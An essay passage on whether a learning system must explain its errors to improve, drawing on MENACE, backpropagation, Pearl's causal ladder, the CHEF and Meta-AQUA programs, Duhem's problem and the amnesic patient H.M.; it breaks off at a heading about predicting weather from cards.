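# Whether explaining a model's decisions is needed to learn from its errors

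## What it takes to learn from an error

A learning system is anything that improves at a task through experience, such as a person practising the piano, a program that plays draughts, or a neural network that sorts X-ray images. Much of that improvement follows mistakes. The system gives a wrong answer or loses a game, something inside it changes, and it errs less often on later attempts. People disagree about what has to happen between the mistake and the change, mainly about whether the learner, or whoever corrects it, must first work out why the mistake happened.

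It seems obvious that a learner must be able to explain its mistakes to learn from them, because otherwise it has no apparent way to choose what to change. A mechanic who doesn't know why an engine stalls can only swap parts at random, and most swaps will do nothing or make matters worse. Learning systems usually have far more parts than engines. Even a modest neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers, and any of them might be at fault. Similarly, any of the dozens of moves in a game of chess might be the one that lost it.

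A learning system can find out what to change without finding out why things went wrong. Two very simple systems do this, one made of matchboxes and one made of two multiplications, and both are small enough to check by hand. The argument therefore has a gap, because it depends on the two tasks being the same.

### Credit assignment

Researchers call the first job credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a system, or which of its decisions, to change after a good or bad result. *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* notes that "blame" would often be the better word. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was writing about the problem by 1961, with games as a leading example. A program that wins at chess learns only that it won, and has to divide the credit among an enormous number of internal decisions. Dividing it equally makes sense only if the decisions contribute more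 or less independently, and in chess they don't, since whether a sacrifice helps or hurts depends on what follows it.

Allen Newell, a founder of AI, doubted in the 1950s that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information about a whole game for a program to learn from it. Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, quotes this doubt with approval, along with Newell's remedy of breaking the task into subgoals so that the program gets many pieces of feedback from each game instead of one.

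In the late 1950s R. M. Friedberg wrote a program that wrote other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. It generated instructions at random, ran the result, and after a success made the instructions in that program more likely to reappear. It eventually solved some extremely easy problems, but took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Credit given to single instructions meant very little, because an instruction is useful only in combination with the ones around it.

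### A machine made of matchboxes

At about the same time, Donald Michie at the University of Edinburgh built a machine that worked using only the sort of information Newell distrusted. He made it from matchboxes because he had little access to a computer. The machine, called MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine), played noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe.

MENACE always moves first, and it has one box for every position it can face on its turn. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, counts 287 such positions, treating rotations and mirror images as one; later builders count 304. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To make a move, the operator finds the box with the current position drawn on it, then shakes and tilts it. The first bead to roll into a V-shaped corner gives the square. The operator leaves the box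 open until the game ends.

The learning step comes next. It takes a few seconds, and nobody examines the game to see where it went wrong. After a win, the operator adds three beads to each open box, in the colour drawn from that box. After a draw, the operator adds one bead of that colour. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that was drawn.

This still involves some credit assignment, which Michie built in by hand. He reasoned that later moves were probably more responsible for the result, so he stocked the boxes with four beads of each colour for the opening move, three for the second, two for the third and one for the fourth. The opening box offers three distinct moves (corner, edge and centre), so it holds twelve beads. A loss removes one of them, and the chance of repeating that opening falls from 4 in 12 (33%) to 3 in 11 (27%). A box for the fourth move might hold three beads,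 each a different colour. A loss there removes the only bead of its colour, so the chance of repeating the move falls from 33% to zero. If a box runs empty, the machine resigns (Scroggs, 2015, *MENACE*).

Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days. According to Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, the machine lost easily at first but was drawing consistently after the twentieth game. Michie then tried to trap it with unsound variations, which worked until MENACE adjusted to them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

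The bead rule can reward bad moves and penalize good ones. Suppose MENACE blunders on its second turn, but the opponent fails to take advantage and MENACE wins. The blunder earns three extra beads, the same as every good move in the game. If the box held three beads for each of four moves, the chance of repeating the blunder in that position rises from 25% to 40%. Similarly, a sound move in a lost game becomes less likely to be played again.

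What rescues the machine is repetition. Take two moves from the same box, with invented but reasonable figures. In a hundred games each, the blunder leads to 30 wins, 10 draws and 60 losses, and the sound move to 50 wins, 40 draws and 10 losses. The blunder collects 90 + 10 − 60 = 40 beads. The sound move collects 150 + 40 − 10 = 180. Both piles grow, oddly enough, even though the blunder loses most of its games. But the machine draws at random from the whole box, so only the shares matter, and the blunder's share shrinks. In general, if a colour has share p of the N beads in a box, and its move gains r beads on average when played while the box as a whole gains r̄, then the expected change in its share after one visit to the box is about

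p × (r − r̄) / N.

A move becomes more likely to be chosen when its results are better than the average for its box. The opponent's mistakes and MENACE's own bad moves elsewhere in the game add noise to r, but over many games this noise affects all the moves in a box roughly equally and cancels out.

Luck doesn't always cancel out in time. A lucky move gets played more often, which gives it more chances to collect beads, while each later correction shrinks as N grows. Michie had a computer version play against a random opponent, and neither of two trial runs reached faultless play. Michie's explanation is that the rewards were too strong, so the machine came to favor some moves too early and never fully corrected this. Michie then revised the program to score each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as above average for a side that usually lost and below average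 for a side that usually won.

In *Machine Learning Explained*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks tested how much MENACE had learned by the end of its training. He simulated it for 4,000 games at a time against three kinds of opponent, then stopped the learning and tested the result against all three. He also tested a player that never learned. It completed a line of three if it could, otherwise blocked the opponent's line if there was one to block, and otherwise moved at random.

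| Player tested (% wins / draws / losses) | Against random play | Against perfect play | Against perfect play with 25% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE before any learning | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| MENACE after 4,000 games with the random player | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| MENACE after 4,000 games with the perfect player | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
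| MENACE after 4,000 games with the 25%-random player | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
| Random moves plus the two rules | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

MENACE improves in every case, so a machine can improve without any account of its errors. But what it learns depends on the opponent it trains against. After thousands of games against a random player, it still loses 72% of its games to a perfect one, hardly better than an untrained machine. After training against a perfect player, it never loses to that player, but it is poor at exploiting mistakes, probably because it never won during training. Brooks also points out that MENACE has no concept of "three in a row", so what it learns about blocking a line in one box doesn't help it in another.

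The last row of the table is the most telling. Two sentences of advice do as much as 4,000 games with a random opponent, and far more when the player then meets a perfect one. Yet the best-trained MENACE beats the two-rule player in all three columns. Knowing what matters in the game saved an enormous amount of practice, but it did not set the limit on how well a learner could play without it. (The two rules are advice given beforehand, admittedly, and not diagnoses of particular defeats.)

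Brooks is sceptical about Michie's original result. Neither Brooks nor others who have simulated MENACE saw it win so much after so few games, and Brooks suspects that Michie chose the training games carefully. If so, Michie himself did much of the credit assignment in those two days.

### Backpropagation

MENACE can only make its past moves more or less common. A neural network, which is a chain of simple calculations, can be adjusted more precisely. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on the total, usually after a fixed transformation. Since every step is known arithmetic, one can calculate how the final error depends on each weight.

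By around 1960, researchers had workable rules for training networks with a single layer of weights. Networks with layers between input and output were harder to train, because the task specifies only the final answer and not what a unit in the middle should have done. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes backpropagation, which became the standard method. Backpropagation runs the network forwards to get an answer, measures the error, and then works backwards from the output, layer by layer.

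Two weights are enough to see how it goes. Let the network compute

output = w2 × w1 × x,

with input x = 1, weights w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, and a target of 2. (The published networks also pass each unit's total through a curved function, which only adds one more factor to each backward step.) Going forwards, the middle unit has the value 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The output should have been 2. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is half the square of the difference, here ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

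The next step is to work backwards from the output. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is the output minus the target, which is −1, so raising the output by a tiny amount lowers the loss by the same amount. Raising w2 a little raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because the middle unit's value is 0.5, so the slope for w2 is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Raising the middle unit's value raises the output by twice as much, because w2 is 2, so the slope for the middle unit is −1 × 2 = −2. Raising w1 raises the middle unit's value by the same amount, because x is 1, so the slope for w1 is also −2.

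The pair (−2, −0.5) is the gradient, a list of how the error would change if each adjustable number in a model were raised slightly on its own. Both entries are negative, so both weights should go up, w1 four times as far as w2. Each weight changes by minus its slope times a small step size. With a step of 0.1, w1 becomes 0.7 and w2 becomes 2.05. The new output is 2.05 × 0.7 × 1 = 1.435, and the loss is about 0.16. A second round brings the output to about 1.70 and the loss to about 0.04.

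The gradient identified where the learner should change and the relative size of each change, but it is strictly accurate only for tiny changes. Applying the slopes to the whole step predicts a fall in the loss of 0.425. The loss actually fell by 0.34 because the slope flattens as the output nears the target. Training therefore consists of many small steps.

The slopes (−2, −0.5) don't explain why the answer was wrong. They contain no information about what the input stands for or why 2 was the right answer. The slope for w1 is larger because w1 is multiplied by w2, which happens to be large, not because w1 was more mistaken. Raising w2 alone to 4 would have corrected the answer just as well as raising w1 alone to 1.

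Rumelhart and colleagues had early evidence that this method can do more than correct a network's answers to old examples. They took two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and wrote them as 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". They trained a network on 100 of these facts, and it then answered the remaining four correctly. They also found units in the network that encoded a person's generation, branch of the family and nationality, though no input mentioned generations or branches. Four facts about families already in the training data are a small test, but the network had learned some structure that carried over to new facts, without anyone explaining its errors to it.

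The model needed 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, or 150,000 presentations, while a child who understands the word "aunt" needs to see the family tree only once.

The method can also fail in ways that more repetition won't fix. Let a different network compute output = (wa × a) + (wb × b), with both weights starting at zero. In every training example, features a and b are both 1 and the target is 2. The slope starts at −2 for both weights, so they rise together and settle at 1 each, which gives the right answer for every training example. If only a matters, the answer should still be 2 when a is 1 and b is 0, but the network gives 1 because half the total weight went to b. An explanation that b is irrelevant could have prevented this error, but the training examples alone could not have supplied it. Someone would have had to know it already, or remove b and see what happened.

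### What "explanation" and "needed" can mean

People use "explanation" for at least three things a learner might have after a mistake, and they often shift from one meaning to another when arguing about whether learning needs explanation.

A credit signal, such as the beads taken from the boxes or the gradient in the network, marks only what to change. A causal account also identifies what brought the failure about, for example that MENACE lost because it left a line open and would have drawn if it had blocked that line. Such an account need not be in words. It could be a diagram, or a set of trials in which someone changes one move at a time and replays the game. A statement in words, which we might ask of a surgeon after a failed operation or of a language model, may report the real cause, in which case researchers call it faithful. It may also be a post-hoc justification, a reason given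 after the decision that may or may not be what produced it. If a player says "I lost my concentration", that statement is a causal account only if the lapse in concentration led to the loss.

The word "explanation" is useful when it refers to the causal account, whether or not anyone states it. A gradient is a borderline case. It describes exactly what would have happened if a weight had been slightly different, so in that sense it is causal and true. But it covers only the inside of the network and doesn't explain why such inputs go with such answers.

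"Needed" is also ambiguous. MENACE and the two-weight network show that a learner can improve without an explanation. The same method, giving one score for a whole attempt, now helps train language models to reason. Anyone who argues that explanation is needed must therefore have in mind a more demanding kind of learning than improvement alone.

One stronger claim is that a learner needs explanations to improve from few examples. Minsky gives the example of Jack, who understands a dog's trick after seeing it once, while his own dog needs hundreds of lessons to learn it. Minsky thinks people can do this because they reflect on their recent thoughts and pick out the ones that helped. For example, a child who finally fills a cup with a spoon might have been frowning at the time, and must avoid concluding that frowning helped. Reward alone would eventually teach the child that frowning is irrelevant,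 but it would take many more attempts than varying one element at a time, even in imagination.

Another claim is that explanations make an improvement carry over to new situations. Minsky borrows an example from Kenneth Haase in which you cover your hands in red paint before repairing a bicycle, so that afterwards the red tools are the ones that are good for bicycles. The scheme is quick and mostly works, but it also paints any tool you tried briefly that made things worse. Someone who remembers what each tool did can leave that one clean. They can also credit the method that led them to the right tool, which may help with jobs unrelated to bicycles. Minsky thought that differences in this skill might account for much of what people call intelligence.

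This is a psychological argument, and Minsky offers no experiments to support it. He also concedes that people make most of their credit assignments without much reflection, and that understanding how one found a solution can be harder than finding it. His claims about few examples and about new situations can be tested, but showing only that a learner improved does not settle either of them.

### Pearl's argument from counterfactuals

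The strongest general argument that explanation is needed comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning about probability and cause. In *AI Can't Reason Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) describe reasoning as a ladder with three rungs. A learner on the lowest rung, association, notices which things occur together, as Pavlov's dogs connected a bell with food. A learner on the middle rung, intervention, can predict what will happen if it acts. A learner on the top rung can handle counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened had one thing been different. Pearl and Mackenzie write that machines must reach the top rung to deal with "responsibility, credit, blame and self-improvement".

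Their example for the gap between the lower two rungs is a pricing program called Charlie. A drugstore's records show that past changes in the price of toothpaste had no effect on sales, so Charlie recommends a higher price, and sales fall. The former manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so the records, though accurate and plentiful, could not show what would happen if the store raised its price alone. For the top rung, they imagine a self-driving car that has had an accident. To learn from it, the car's program would have to work out what would have happened if it had not honked at the drunken pedestrian. They think more data will not answer that, and that the program needs a model of causes, in which drink impairs judgement, which makes people move erratically, so a horn may affect this pedestrian differently from others.

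The argument is roughly that, to improve after a failure, a learner has to decide which of its actions to blame. An action deserves blame only if things would have gone better without it. Since the learner did take the action, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. The learner has to compute that, which requires a model of what causes what.

MENACE appears to refute this, since it improves without computing anything of the kind. It avoids the step about missing records. It has no record of how this game would have gone with another move, but its beads are a sort of record of how other games went when it reached the same position and made the other move, and it relies on the averages. This works only because MENACE picks its moves by chance. The bead that rolls out doesn't depend on the opponent's mood or skill that day, so a move that does well on average really is the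 better move against that opponent. Charlie couldn't rely on averages in this way, because the old manager's prices moved with the competition's. MENACE is on the middle rung of the ladder, since it runs thousands of small experiments instead of imagining how a game would have gone.

That substitution works only when the same situation recurs many times, the learner is free to try the alternatives, and failure does little harm. Noughts and crosses meets all three conditions. Pearl and Mackenzie allow for such cases, writing that machines can reach the higher rungs in closed domains with inviolable rules, such as chess. Driving meets none of the conditions, and no one will let a car honk at a thousand drunken pedestrians to find the average outcome. Read this way, the argument makes a strong case that a learner needs counterfactuals, or something that serves the same purpose, when errors are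 rare and harmful and the next situation will not resemble the last. It does not show that a learner always needs them to improve. Pearl and Mackenzie also claim that causal models let a machine predict the results of untried actions and transfer its skills to new situations.

Pearl has since changed his mind about where a causal model can come from. In 2018 the essay presented causal models as a replacement for "ever-more data". A later post, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, reports that in a cover story for *AMSTAT News* Pearl accepted that a learner can pick up causal knowledge from data if the data contain descriptions of causes, as a great deal of human writing does. This doesn't change the argument about blame, because a learner that has read about the effects of alcohol still has to apply that knowledge to a particular accident.

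## Early programs that explained their failures before repairing them

From the 1970s to the 1990s, AI researchers built programs that could go back through their own reasoning after a failure, look for the fault and then decide on a repair. This is roughly what Pearl and Mackenzie would ask of their car after its accident. The programs kept their knowledge as statements and rules that a person could read. Some learned a great deal from a single failure, but only because their designers had already given them a great deal of knowledge.

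### Tracing a false belief to its assumptions

*Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes a program that analysed electronic circuits. The program stored each fact it deduced with a justification, which listed the rule and the earlier facts that had produced it. Users could read the justifications to see how the program had reached a result. When an analysis failed, the program used them to reduce the number of possibilities it still had to search. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a general version of this bookkeeping, called a truth maintenance system, which other reasoning programs could use as a component.

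A bicycle lamp is enough to show the method. Suppose a program holds these beliefs:

1. The battery is charged (assumed).
2. The bulb is sound (assumed).
3. The switch is on (observed).
4. Current reaches the bulb (from 1 and 3).
5. The lamp is lit (from 2 and 4).

Someone reports that the lamp is dark, which contradicts belief 5. The program looks up the justification for 5 and finds 2 and 4, then looks up 4 and finds 1 and 3. The switch was observed to be on, so the suspects are the two assumptions, about the battery and the bulb. The program records that these two can't both hold while the switch is on and the lamp is dark, and it withdraws one of them, say the assumption about the battery. Beliefs 4 and 5 now have no support, so the program withdraws them too. If a voltmeter later shows that the battery is charged, the program restores beliefs 1 and 4 without working them out again, and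 withdraws the assumption about the bulb instead.

Recording justifications can save a program a lot of searching. A simpler program that hits a contradiction undoes its latest guess and tries again. If it had made ten more yes-or-no guesses about the rest of the bicycle after the two about the lamp, it might try all 1,024 combinations of those ten before it reconsidered the bulb. A program with justifications goes straight back to its guesses about the lamp, which is why Stallman and Sussman called their method dependency-directed backtracking. It also avoids repeating mistakes. *An Assumption Based TMS*, which presents a later design, describes a truth maintenance system as a store of every inference made so far, so that the program need not repeat inferences or run into the same contradictions again.

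The list of beliefs fully and faithfully explains why the program concluded that the lamp was lit, because the program wrote the list as it drew the conclusion. Backpropagation also works backwards from an error, but it gives every weight a share of the correction, whereas the justifications rule out most of the program's beliefs as causes of the error.

However, the justifications narrow the fault down to the battery or the bulb without identifying which. And if the real cause is a broken wire, the program will never find it, because it relied on the wire being intact without ever stating that as a belief.

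### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

According to *Issues in the Justification-Based Diagnosis of Planning Failures*, a planner can analyse a failure only if it can identify the assumptions behind its plan and the part each one played in the reasoning. It must then choose a repair, and knowing which assumption failed doesn't always determine which repair to make.

Kristian Hammond's program CHEF, which planned Szechwan meals, is probably the best-known attempt to explain failures before repairing them. CHEF made new recipes by altering old ones. When asked for a stir-fry of beef and broccoli, it took a recipe for beef and green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli, so the beef and broccoli went into the pan together. A simulated kitchen then carried out the recipe. The beef was fine, but the broccoli was soggy, and CHEF's goal was for it to be crisp.

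CHEF chained backwards from the soggy broccoli through its rules about cooking. The broccoli was soggy because it had cooked in liquid. The liquid came from the beef, since meat gives off juice when stir-fried, and it reached the broccoli because both were in the pan at once.

CHEF then removed the food-specific details from its explanation, leaving a general type of failure in which a side effect of one action spoils a condition that another action needs at the same time. CHEF stored general repairs for each type of failure. For this type, it could separate the two actions, replace either one, or add a step to remove the side effect as it appears. It used the explanation to turn these repairs into specific changes to the recipe, and selected the one that separated the actions. The new recipe cooked the broccoli and the beef separately and combined them afterwards.

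The complaint alone would not have been enough to choose this repair, because broccoli also goes soggy when it is overcooked, and the repair then is to cook it for less time. Hammond argues in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that a detailed description of the causes of a failure lets a planner choose between repairs.

CHEF also used the explanation to avoid the problem next time. It had learned which features of a request predict the failure: a meat that gives off juice, a vegetable that should stay crisp, and stir-frying. When asked for chicken and snow peas, it predicted soggy snow peas before it had a recipe, so it started from the beef and broccoli recipe it had already repaired for the same problem. *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (Hammond, 1986) contrasts this "anticipate and avoid" approach with the "create and debug"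 approach of earlier planners, which would have made the soggy dish first and then fixed it.

MENACE had to learn about each position separately, while CHEF applied what it learned from one failure with beef and broccoli to chicken and snow peas. Minsky had this kind of learning in mind when he compared Jack with his dog. But Hammond had supplied CHEF's rules about cooking, including the fact that meat gives off juice. The kitchen was a simulation that ran on the same kind of rules, so CHEF's explanations could hardly be wrong. Hammond's examples show that the method can work, but they don't show how much worse CHEF would have done without it.

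### Meta-AQUA and the value of explaining

In *Introspective multistrategy learning*, Cox and Ram (1999) ran a comparison using Meta-AQUA, a program that diagnosed faults in its own reasoning. Meta-AQUA read short computer-generated stories about a household whose members get bored, play ball and are sometimes raided by the police. When something odd happened in a story, the program tried to explain why. The story often gave the real reason later.

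If Meta-AQUA gave a wrong answer or none, it first compared a record of its reasoning with stored patterns of failure to explain what had gone wrong. It then used that explanation to set learning goals, which were specific changes to make to its knowledge. Finally, it planned the order in which to run its learning methods to achieve those goals.

In one story given to the program Meta-AQUA, a police dog barks at a vase. This conflicted with the program's rule that dogs bark only at living things that threaten them. The program learned from the story that dogs also bark when they detect drugs, and filed this explanation under dogs barking at containers. In the next story the dog barks at a rug, which is not a container, so the program failed to find the explanation. It first treated the situation as new and set out to acquire an explanation. It discovered its mistake only after starting this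 repair, when it went to store the new explanation and found a similar one already in memory. The fault was in how the first explanation had been filed, so the program changed its goal, merged the two explanations and filed the result under dogs barking at possible hiding places.

The comparison used 166 stories in six sequences. Three versions of the program read each sequence. The full version went through all three stages. A middle version explained its failures but set no learning goals, so each fault it found triggered a learning method directly, and the methods ran in random order. The last version never learned. For each odd or interesting event, a version scored one point for asking a question, one for giving any answer, and one more if the researchers judged the answer correct.

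| Version of Meta-AQUA | Average score per sequence | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Explains failures, sets learning goals, plans the repair | 93.67 | 57–120 |
| Explains failures, then repairs in random order | 76.00 | 49–102 |
| No learning | 46.67 | 27–60 |

The full version scored highest in all six sequences, though its lead over the middle version varied from 4 points to 37. In the fourth sequence, where the learning methods interfered with one another most, the full version gave 25 correct answers, the middle version 7 and the version without learning 1. The middle version also went through 26 episodes of learning, compared with 8 for the full version, and on one story it scored lower than the version without learning. The order of the methods matters because one can undo another. For example, suppose one method deletes memories that the program has little confidence in, and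 another raises its confidence in useful ones. If the deletion runs first, it will remove some of the useful memories.

Cox and Ram conclude that "introspection is necessary for effective learning", but their experiment doesn't establish this, because both versions that learned had an explanation of each failure. It shows that a program with several ways to repair itself benefits from deciding what to repair, and in what order. The version that explained its failures and then made repairs at random still achieved about 62% of the full version's gain over no learning, but some of that gain might have come without the explanation. In a footnote, Cox and Ram leave a test without the explanatory stage to future research. They also concede that explaining has drawbacks, and that in very complex situations, or with little information, it may be better to carry on than to try to work out exactly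 what caused a failure.

### Learning from one example and a theory

Meta-AQUA used a form of explanation-based learning to turn the story of one dog into a general rule. A program that learns this way needs only one example, but it also needs a theory of the domain, a set of rules from which it can prove why the example fits the concept being learned. It keeps the features used in the proof and drops the rest. The paper *Explanation-based learning* contrasts this with inductive learning, which looks for what many examples have in common.

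Suppose someone shows the program a red china cup with a handle. The program has a theory that a cup is something people can drink from, and that people can drink from a thing if it holds liquid and they can lift it. Further rules link these conditions to visible features such as a hollow top, a flat base, a handle and low weight. The program then proves from this theory that the object is a cup. The proof uses the handle and the hollow top but not the colour, so the new rule for recognizing cups leaves colour out. A program without the theory would have to see cups of other colours to learn that colour doesn't matter.

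The network that split its weight between two features lacked this kind of knowledge, but the knowledge helps only if it is correct. If the theory of cups included the false claim that only china can hold hot liquid, the program would add "made of china" to its rule, and seeing more china cups would never correct it. The proof would be valid and accurately describe how the program reached its conclusion, but the conclusion would still be wrong.

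Even when the theory is perfect, the new rule only makes the program faster. The rule follows from the theory, so the program could in principle have recognized the cup all along by working through the proof. Researchers therefore used the method mainly to speed up problem-solving programs. One of these was PRODIGY, whose learning component Steven Minton developed. When PRODIGY reached a dead end, it could explain why the choice that led there was bound to fail and turn the explanation into a rule against similar choices.

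Minton found that such rules can make a program slower, even when every one of them is correct. The program has to check whether a rule applies each time it faces a decision, and checking takes time. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state the condition for a rule to be worth having, which is that its total benefit must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Per decision, this comes to

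gain = (time saved when the rule applies × how often it applies) − time needed to check it.

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies to only one decision in 50. It saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision, so if checking it takes 6 milliseconds, the program would run faster without it. Researchers called this the utility problem. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes individual rules that take very long to check from large numbers of quick rules that can together take as long. To address the problem, PRODIGY chose which rules to keep by estimating from practice problems how much time each one took and saved.

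A later result raises doubts about whether PRODIGY needed to fail in order to learn. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* argues that the method speeds up only those kinds of problem for which the program can find explanations that don't loop back on themselves. It also presents a program, STATIC, which analysed the rules of a type of problem without solving any problems. STATIC matched PRODIGY's performance in every problem area Minton had used. In those areas the rules already contained everything worth learning, and the failures only directed PRODIGY to the parts it should analyse.

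### Duhem's problem

All these programs assumed their general rules were correct and looked for the fault elsewhere. Scientists can't always do that, because the theory itself may be wrong. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a theory in isolation. To derive a prediction, a scientist has to add assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and whatever might interfere. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but Duhem wrote of the experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo, 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*).

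The program with the bicycle lamp was in the same position once it had narrowed the fault to the battery or the bulb. The records were already complete, so better ones would not have helped.

Probability can help. The philosopher Jon Dorling showed how in *Bayesian personalism, the methodology of scientific research programmes, and Duhem's problem* (1979), using a puzzle about the moon. Astronomers had observed that the moon was very gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and people took it as a triumph for Newton. In the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched. But hardly anyone gave up Newton. They gave up an auxiliary assumption instead, which was that nothing on Earth, such as friction from the tides, was changing the length of the day enough to matter. (If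 the Earth turns more slowly, the moon appears to speed up.)

This can look like dogmatism. We can check whether it was by giving the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treating the two as independent. We then need the probability of the moon's observed motion under each of the four combinations of true and false. If both are true, the motion is impossible. If the auxiliary is false, some unknown disturbance is at work, and the chance that it has the right size and direction is perhaps 1 in 20, whether or not the theory is true. If only the theory is false, a rival theory has to produce the effect without any disturbance. If we assume that one rival in ten would produce this kind of effect at all, and that such a rival would also have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the details right, the probability is 1 in 200.

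| Theory | Auxiliary | Probability beforehand | Probability of the observation | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.0180 | 0.887 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 1/200 | 0.0003 | 0.015 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.0020 | 0.099 |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of all four products, 0.0203. The theory is true in the first two rows, which add up to a probability of 0.887, hardly lower than before. The auxiliary's probability, the sum of the first and third rows, has fallen from 0.6 to 0.015. Dorling thought that only one rival in 50 would produce the effect, which makes the third figure 1 in 1,000. The theory's probability is then 0.897 and the auxiliary's is 0.003.

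Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that the auxiliary takes the blame mainly because the theory's rivals could not explain the moon's motion either, rather than because the auxiliary was less probable to begin with. If the starting figures are exchanged, so that the theory has 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 while the auxiliary drops to 0.067. If the rivals could explain the motion easily, the 1/200 in the table would become 1/2. With the original starting figures, the theory would then fall from 0.9 to 0.36, and the auxiliary would stay at 0.6. Dorling thinks that Marx's prediction of falling living standards for workers was in this position, since rival theories could easily explain the rise that took place.

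Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, doesn't accept that this solves Duhem's problem. Mayo argues that the calculation reconstructs a verdict scientists had already reached, and that the problem then becomes whether the probabilities are right. If the probabilities for the theory and the auxiliary assumption were swapped, an equally valid calculation would blame the theory. Mayo adds that scientists who blamed an auxiliary assumption based on their degrees of belief would be told to find evidence that it was at fault.

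Dorling's partial answer is that the verdict hardly depends on the starting probabilities. The auxiliary gets most of the blame whether its starting probability is a little under 0.5 or as high as 0.99. But this answer doesn't cover the figure for the rival theories, which determines the outcome. Dorling had to estimate that figure from what a typical scientist of the time would have thought, and Mayo's objection is strongest there. The verdict in the moon case turned out well, since astronomers now agree that the tides are slowing the Earth's rotation, but they know this from separate evidence about the tides and the Earth, not from the calculation.

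The calculation needs a list of the hypotheses that might be wrong and a model of how likely the failure would be under each combination of them. The zero in the first row, for example, depends on someone knowing that the theory and the auxiliary together rule the observation out. The calculation doesn't need a record of how the astronomers derived their prediction or why they believed it. A learner can therefore place blame sensibly without being able to reconstruct its own reasoning, if it knows enough about how things fail.

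For everyday faults, that knowledge can come from counting. Suppose a cyclist has kept count and found that the battery is flat on one evening in five and the bulb has blown on one in 20, independently of each other. The lamp is then dark on 24% of evenings, and the battery is flat on 83% of those. A cyclist who charges the battery first will usually be fixing a real fault, even without knowing how a battery lights a lamp. But the counts cover only the battery and the bulb, so if the fault is in the wire, they help no more than the justifications did.

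## People who improve without knowing why, and who explain what they did not do

People often learn as that cyclist did, by keeping track of what tends to go wrong. They are useful subjects for this question because a researcher can measure whether they improve at a task and also ask them what they did and why. Their answers often don't match their performance.

### A man who forgot his lessons

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known as H.M. The operation greatly reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form lasting memories of new events. He kept his above-average intelligence and could still follow a conversation.

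*The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes a test that the psychologist Brenda Milner gave H.M. He had to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. He learned the skill over ten trials and kept it across three days, though at the end he had no memory of doing the task before.

In a 2013 summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Milner wrote that H.M. had learned mirror drawing "at a normal rate". Her original report gave no figures for healthy people, however, and on later movement tests H.M. started out worse than they did. He still improved from day to day, and he retained the mirror-drawing skill for nearly a year.

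Mirror drawing is hard because the usual way of correcting a movement increases the error. If the pencil drifts a centimetre to one side of the line, the mirror shows it a centimetre to the other side, and the natural correction moves the hand another centimetre the wrong way, doubling the error. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* cites evidence that people's automatic adjustments still work against them in mirror tasks after a few days of practice, although its own experiment found that this tendency slowly weakens. It is therefore somewhat puzzling how H.M. learned mirror drawing.

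In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer say they think people have read too much into H.M.'s success. They point out that he received spoken instructions every time he did the task. They also cite patients with similar damage who got better at using unfamiliar tools, but only when someone told them again each day what the tools were for. They think these patients became more precise without acquiring the whole skill, because a skilled person knows how to start.

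This is a fair objection to the idea that skill needs no knowledge. But the instructions described the task to H.M., not what he had done wrong the day before. He may well have thought about his errors as he made them, since he could hold things in mind for short periods. He still kept his improvement the next day, after he had forgotten any such thoughts.

He could not learn everything this way. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes a maze made of bolt-heads on a board, with 28 points at which he had to choose a direction. A counter clicked at every wrong step, so he got far more feedback than MENACE did. Healthy people of similar age and intelligence mastered the maze in fewer than 25 trials, but H.M. made no progress in 215. When the researchers covered most of the board, leaving a path short enough to hold in mind, he learned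 it after 155 trials. Learning that path didn't help him at all with a slightly longer one.

### Predicting the weather from cards

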